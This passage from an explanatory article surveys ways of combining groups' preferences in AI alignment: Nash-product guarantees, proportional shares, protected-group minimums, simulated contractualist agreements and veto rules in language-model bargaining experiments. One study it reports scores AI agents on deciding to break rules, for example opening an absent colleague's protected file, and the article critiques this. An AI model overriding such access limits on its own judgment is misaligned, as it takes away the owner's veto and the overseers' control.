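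(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where utilities run from 0 to 1, and β can be any positive number. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer with the higher utility. If β is 1, people choose the best answer over the worst 73 percent of the time, and each group is sure of about 92 percent of its best average. If β is 4, they do so 98 percent of the time, but the guarantee falls to about 48 percent. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

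This guarantee sets a minimum for each group, but the minimum can be lower than what the group started with. If the untrained model is worth 0.6 to a group and the group's best lottery is worth 1, a guarantee of 48 percent allows training to reduce the group's value to 0.48. The minimum applies to the group's average, so it doesn't protect individual members. No group can block what another group gets. The method can satisfy many groups because a chatbot can give different people different answers, which is impossible for an AI making one decision that affects everyone.

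### A share of influence

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give groups influence in proportion to their size, where a group is everyone with the same favourite option. Pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on each group's size. If 80 percent of people prefer some other option to c, at most 20 percent can have c as their favourite. The method makes each option's probability proportional to its group's limit.

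Suppose 50 percent of people rank three options a, b, c, 30 percent rank them b, a, c, and 20 percent rank them c, b, a. The limits are 50 percent for a, 50 percent for b and 20 percent for c. They add up to 120 percent, so the AI scales them down and chooses a and b with a probability of 41.7 percent each and c with a probability of 16.7 percent. People who like c best get five sixths of their proportional share.

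In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, two standard training methods gave some group's favourite no chance. The new method gave every group's favourite at least 49 percent of its proportional share, but its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in about 60 percent of comparisons, compared with about 78 percent for the standard methods. With 20 options, no method based only on pairwise comparisons could guarantee every group more than 10 percent of its share in every case.

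Kim and colleagues also limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. For a tenth of the population, this limit is still 55 percent. In the film test, misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6 percentage points under the most common training method, and by less than a tenth of a point under one version of the new method.

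Like the fair-share guarantee that comes with a random dictator, a share of the probability doesn't limit how bad the other options can be. In Cederborg's example, 51 percent of people would mildly like to hurt everyone else. With only two options, the method hurts the minority 51 percent of the time. The minority has no baseline and can't block either option.

### Minimum levels for groups

Other methods do set minimum levels. One, in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), decides whom to ask when collecting training data. Developers often can't afford to ask people about every comparison, so they let an AI guess the remaining answers, and its guesses are better for some people than for others. The method defines a person's utility as the accuracy of the training data about them.

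Asking people questions wherever their answers would most improve average accuracy can leave a group far below the minimum it needs, even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. Ding and colleagues prove that if the minimums are achievable together and each person belongs to exactly one group, the groups can be weighted so that a best allocation meets every minimum. A weighted sum can therefore respect the minimums, but the designer has to find the right weights for each case. In the experiments, a method that prioritized a chosen group and poorly represented people closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on true answers alone, using true answers for only 20 percent of the comparisons.

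These minimums could rule out some ways of spending the budget but no behaviour by the finished model, since a group with perfectly accurate data could still lose to a majority.

The method in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) is the closest that training has come to using a stated baseline. It maximizes a target population's utility while requiring that a protected group's average welfare not fall below a specified minimum. This applies the filter from bargaining theory to the group's average, so the group does block any policy that would put that average below the minimum. Because the method estimates utilities from a limited number of comparisons, Latham and Moharrami prove only that any violation is likely to be small.

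The minimum also needs a meaningful zero. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, a person's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their utilities. Adding 10 to all of a group's utilities would not change the predicted choices, so the data can't show whether a policy gives the group 5 or 15. A designer could solve this by measuring welfare relative to the untrained model, for example, but that is also a choice of baseline.

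### Which compromises people prefer

Designers also have to choose how to combine the groups' gains, and there is some evidence about what ordinary people think is fair. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described how three proposals would affect three equally large groups, such as by making medical visits cheaper or waiting times shorter, and participants chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise.

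In one example, a proposal saves the first of three groups $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another proposal saves all three $51 each. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the higher Nash product, 132,651 to 10,201.

The researchers ran four versions of the study with different charts and 102 participants in each. The table covers questions on which the sum and the product disagreed, with 216 responses per version. Random guessing would have put each rule at 33 percent.

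| Charts shown | Agreed with the product | Agreed with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 76 percent | 12 percent |
| Volumes | 67 percent | 18 percent |
| Both | 73 percent | 11 percent |
| None | 54 percent | 17 percent |

The preference for the product is large, and the charts don't explain it. The proposal with the largest total also had the largest area, so the area charts should have favoured the sum, but they produced the strongest support for the product.

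Moore and colleagues set the disagreement point at 1 for every group, which was also the lowest benefit that any proposal offered. No group could fall below its baseline, so the study doesn't show whether people would want groups to have a veto. The formula multiplies the benefits without subtracting the 1, so it effectively measures them from 0. A much lower baseline could reverse its ranking of the proposals. If every group's baseline were $30 lower, the products in the example would be 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 for the equal proposal and 31 × 131 × 131 = 531,991 for the unequal one. Nash bargaining with a disastrous disagreement point could therefore select the kind of compromise that most participants rejected.

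### Agreements simulated by a model

A language model could also estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes doing this for unusual or important decisions and following ordinary rules for the rest. An agreement is acceptable only if nobody uses deception, manipulation or coercion and everyone expects to do better than their baseline, which is their best alternative outside the agreement. The ideal agreement maximizes the product of people's gains over what they would have without cooperation.

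An AI that maximizes the product of people's gains still needs the condition that everyone gains, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If three people's gains are −3, −4 and 2, the product is 24, whereas gains of 2 each give a product of 8. An AI that maximized the product alone would choose the first outcome, which harms two people.

The researchers tested several models on 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule. In half of them, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, for example when the agent needed to open a protected file belonging to a colleague whom nobody could reach. Models that simply applied rules did poorly on that half. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly all 240 right, but needed much more computation. The researchers had written the correct answers themselves, so the test doesn't show that the absent colleague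 would have agreed. A rule against opening someone's files gives that person a veto, and the simulation replaces that veto with the model's guess about how the person would use it.

The guess may also reflect unfairness in how people negotiate. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) warns that models trained on human negotiations learn to reproduce their wasted opportunities and imbalances of power. If poor people often settle for too little in the training data, a simulated poor person may do the same.

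Models seem to use a veto sensibly when they are told exactly what the fallback is. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a model represent three groups and told them what each group would get if a vote failed. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 left some group below its fallback. When all three groups had to agree, it passed only two offers, and both benefited everyone.

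A further 60 games under unanimity used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In these games, the representative of the group most at risk first asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, and another representative then chose the only plan to go to a vote. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 to the three groups. The second group asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group vetoed it, so all three groups got the fallback.

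Ali ran each game twice, once with a display that showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. Across both versions, the threatened group vetoed all 83 harmful offers, and all three groups accepted all 37 that helped everyone. Proposers offered a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of the 60 games without the display, compared with 31 of the 60 with it. Putting the threatened group's request straight to a vote would have given every game a plan that was better for all three groups than the fallback.
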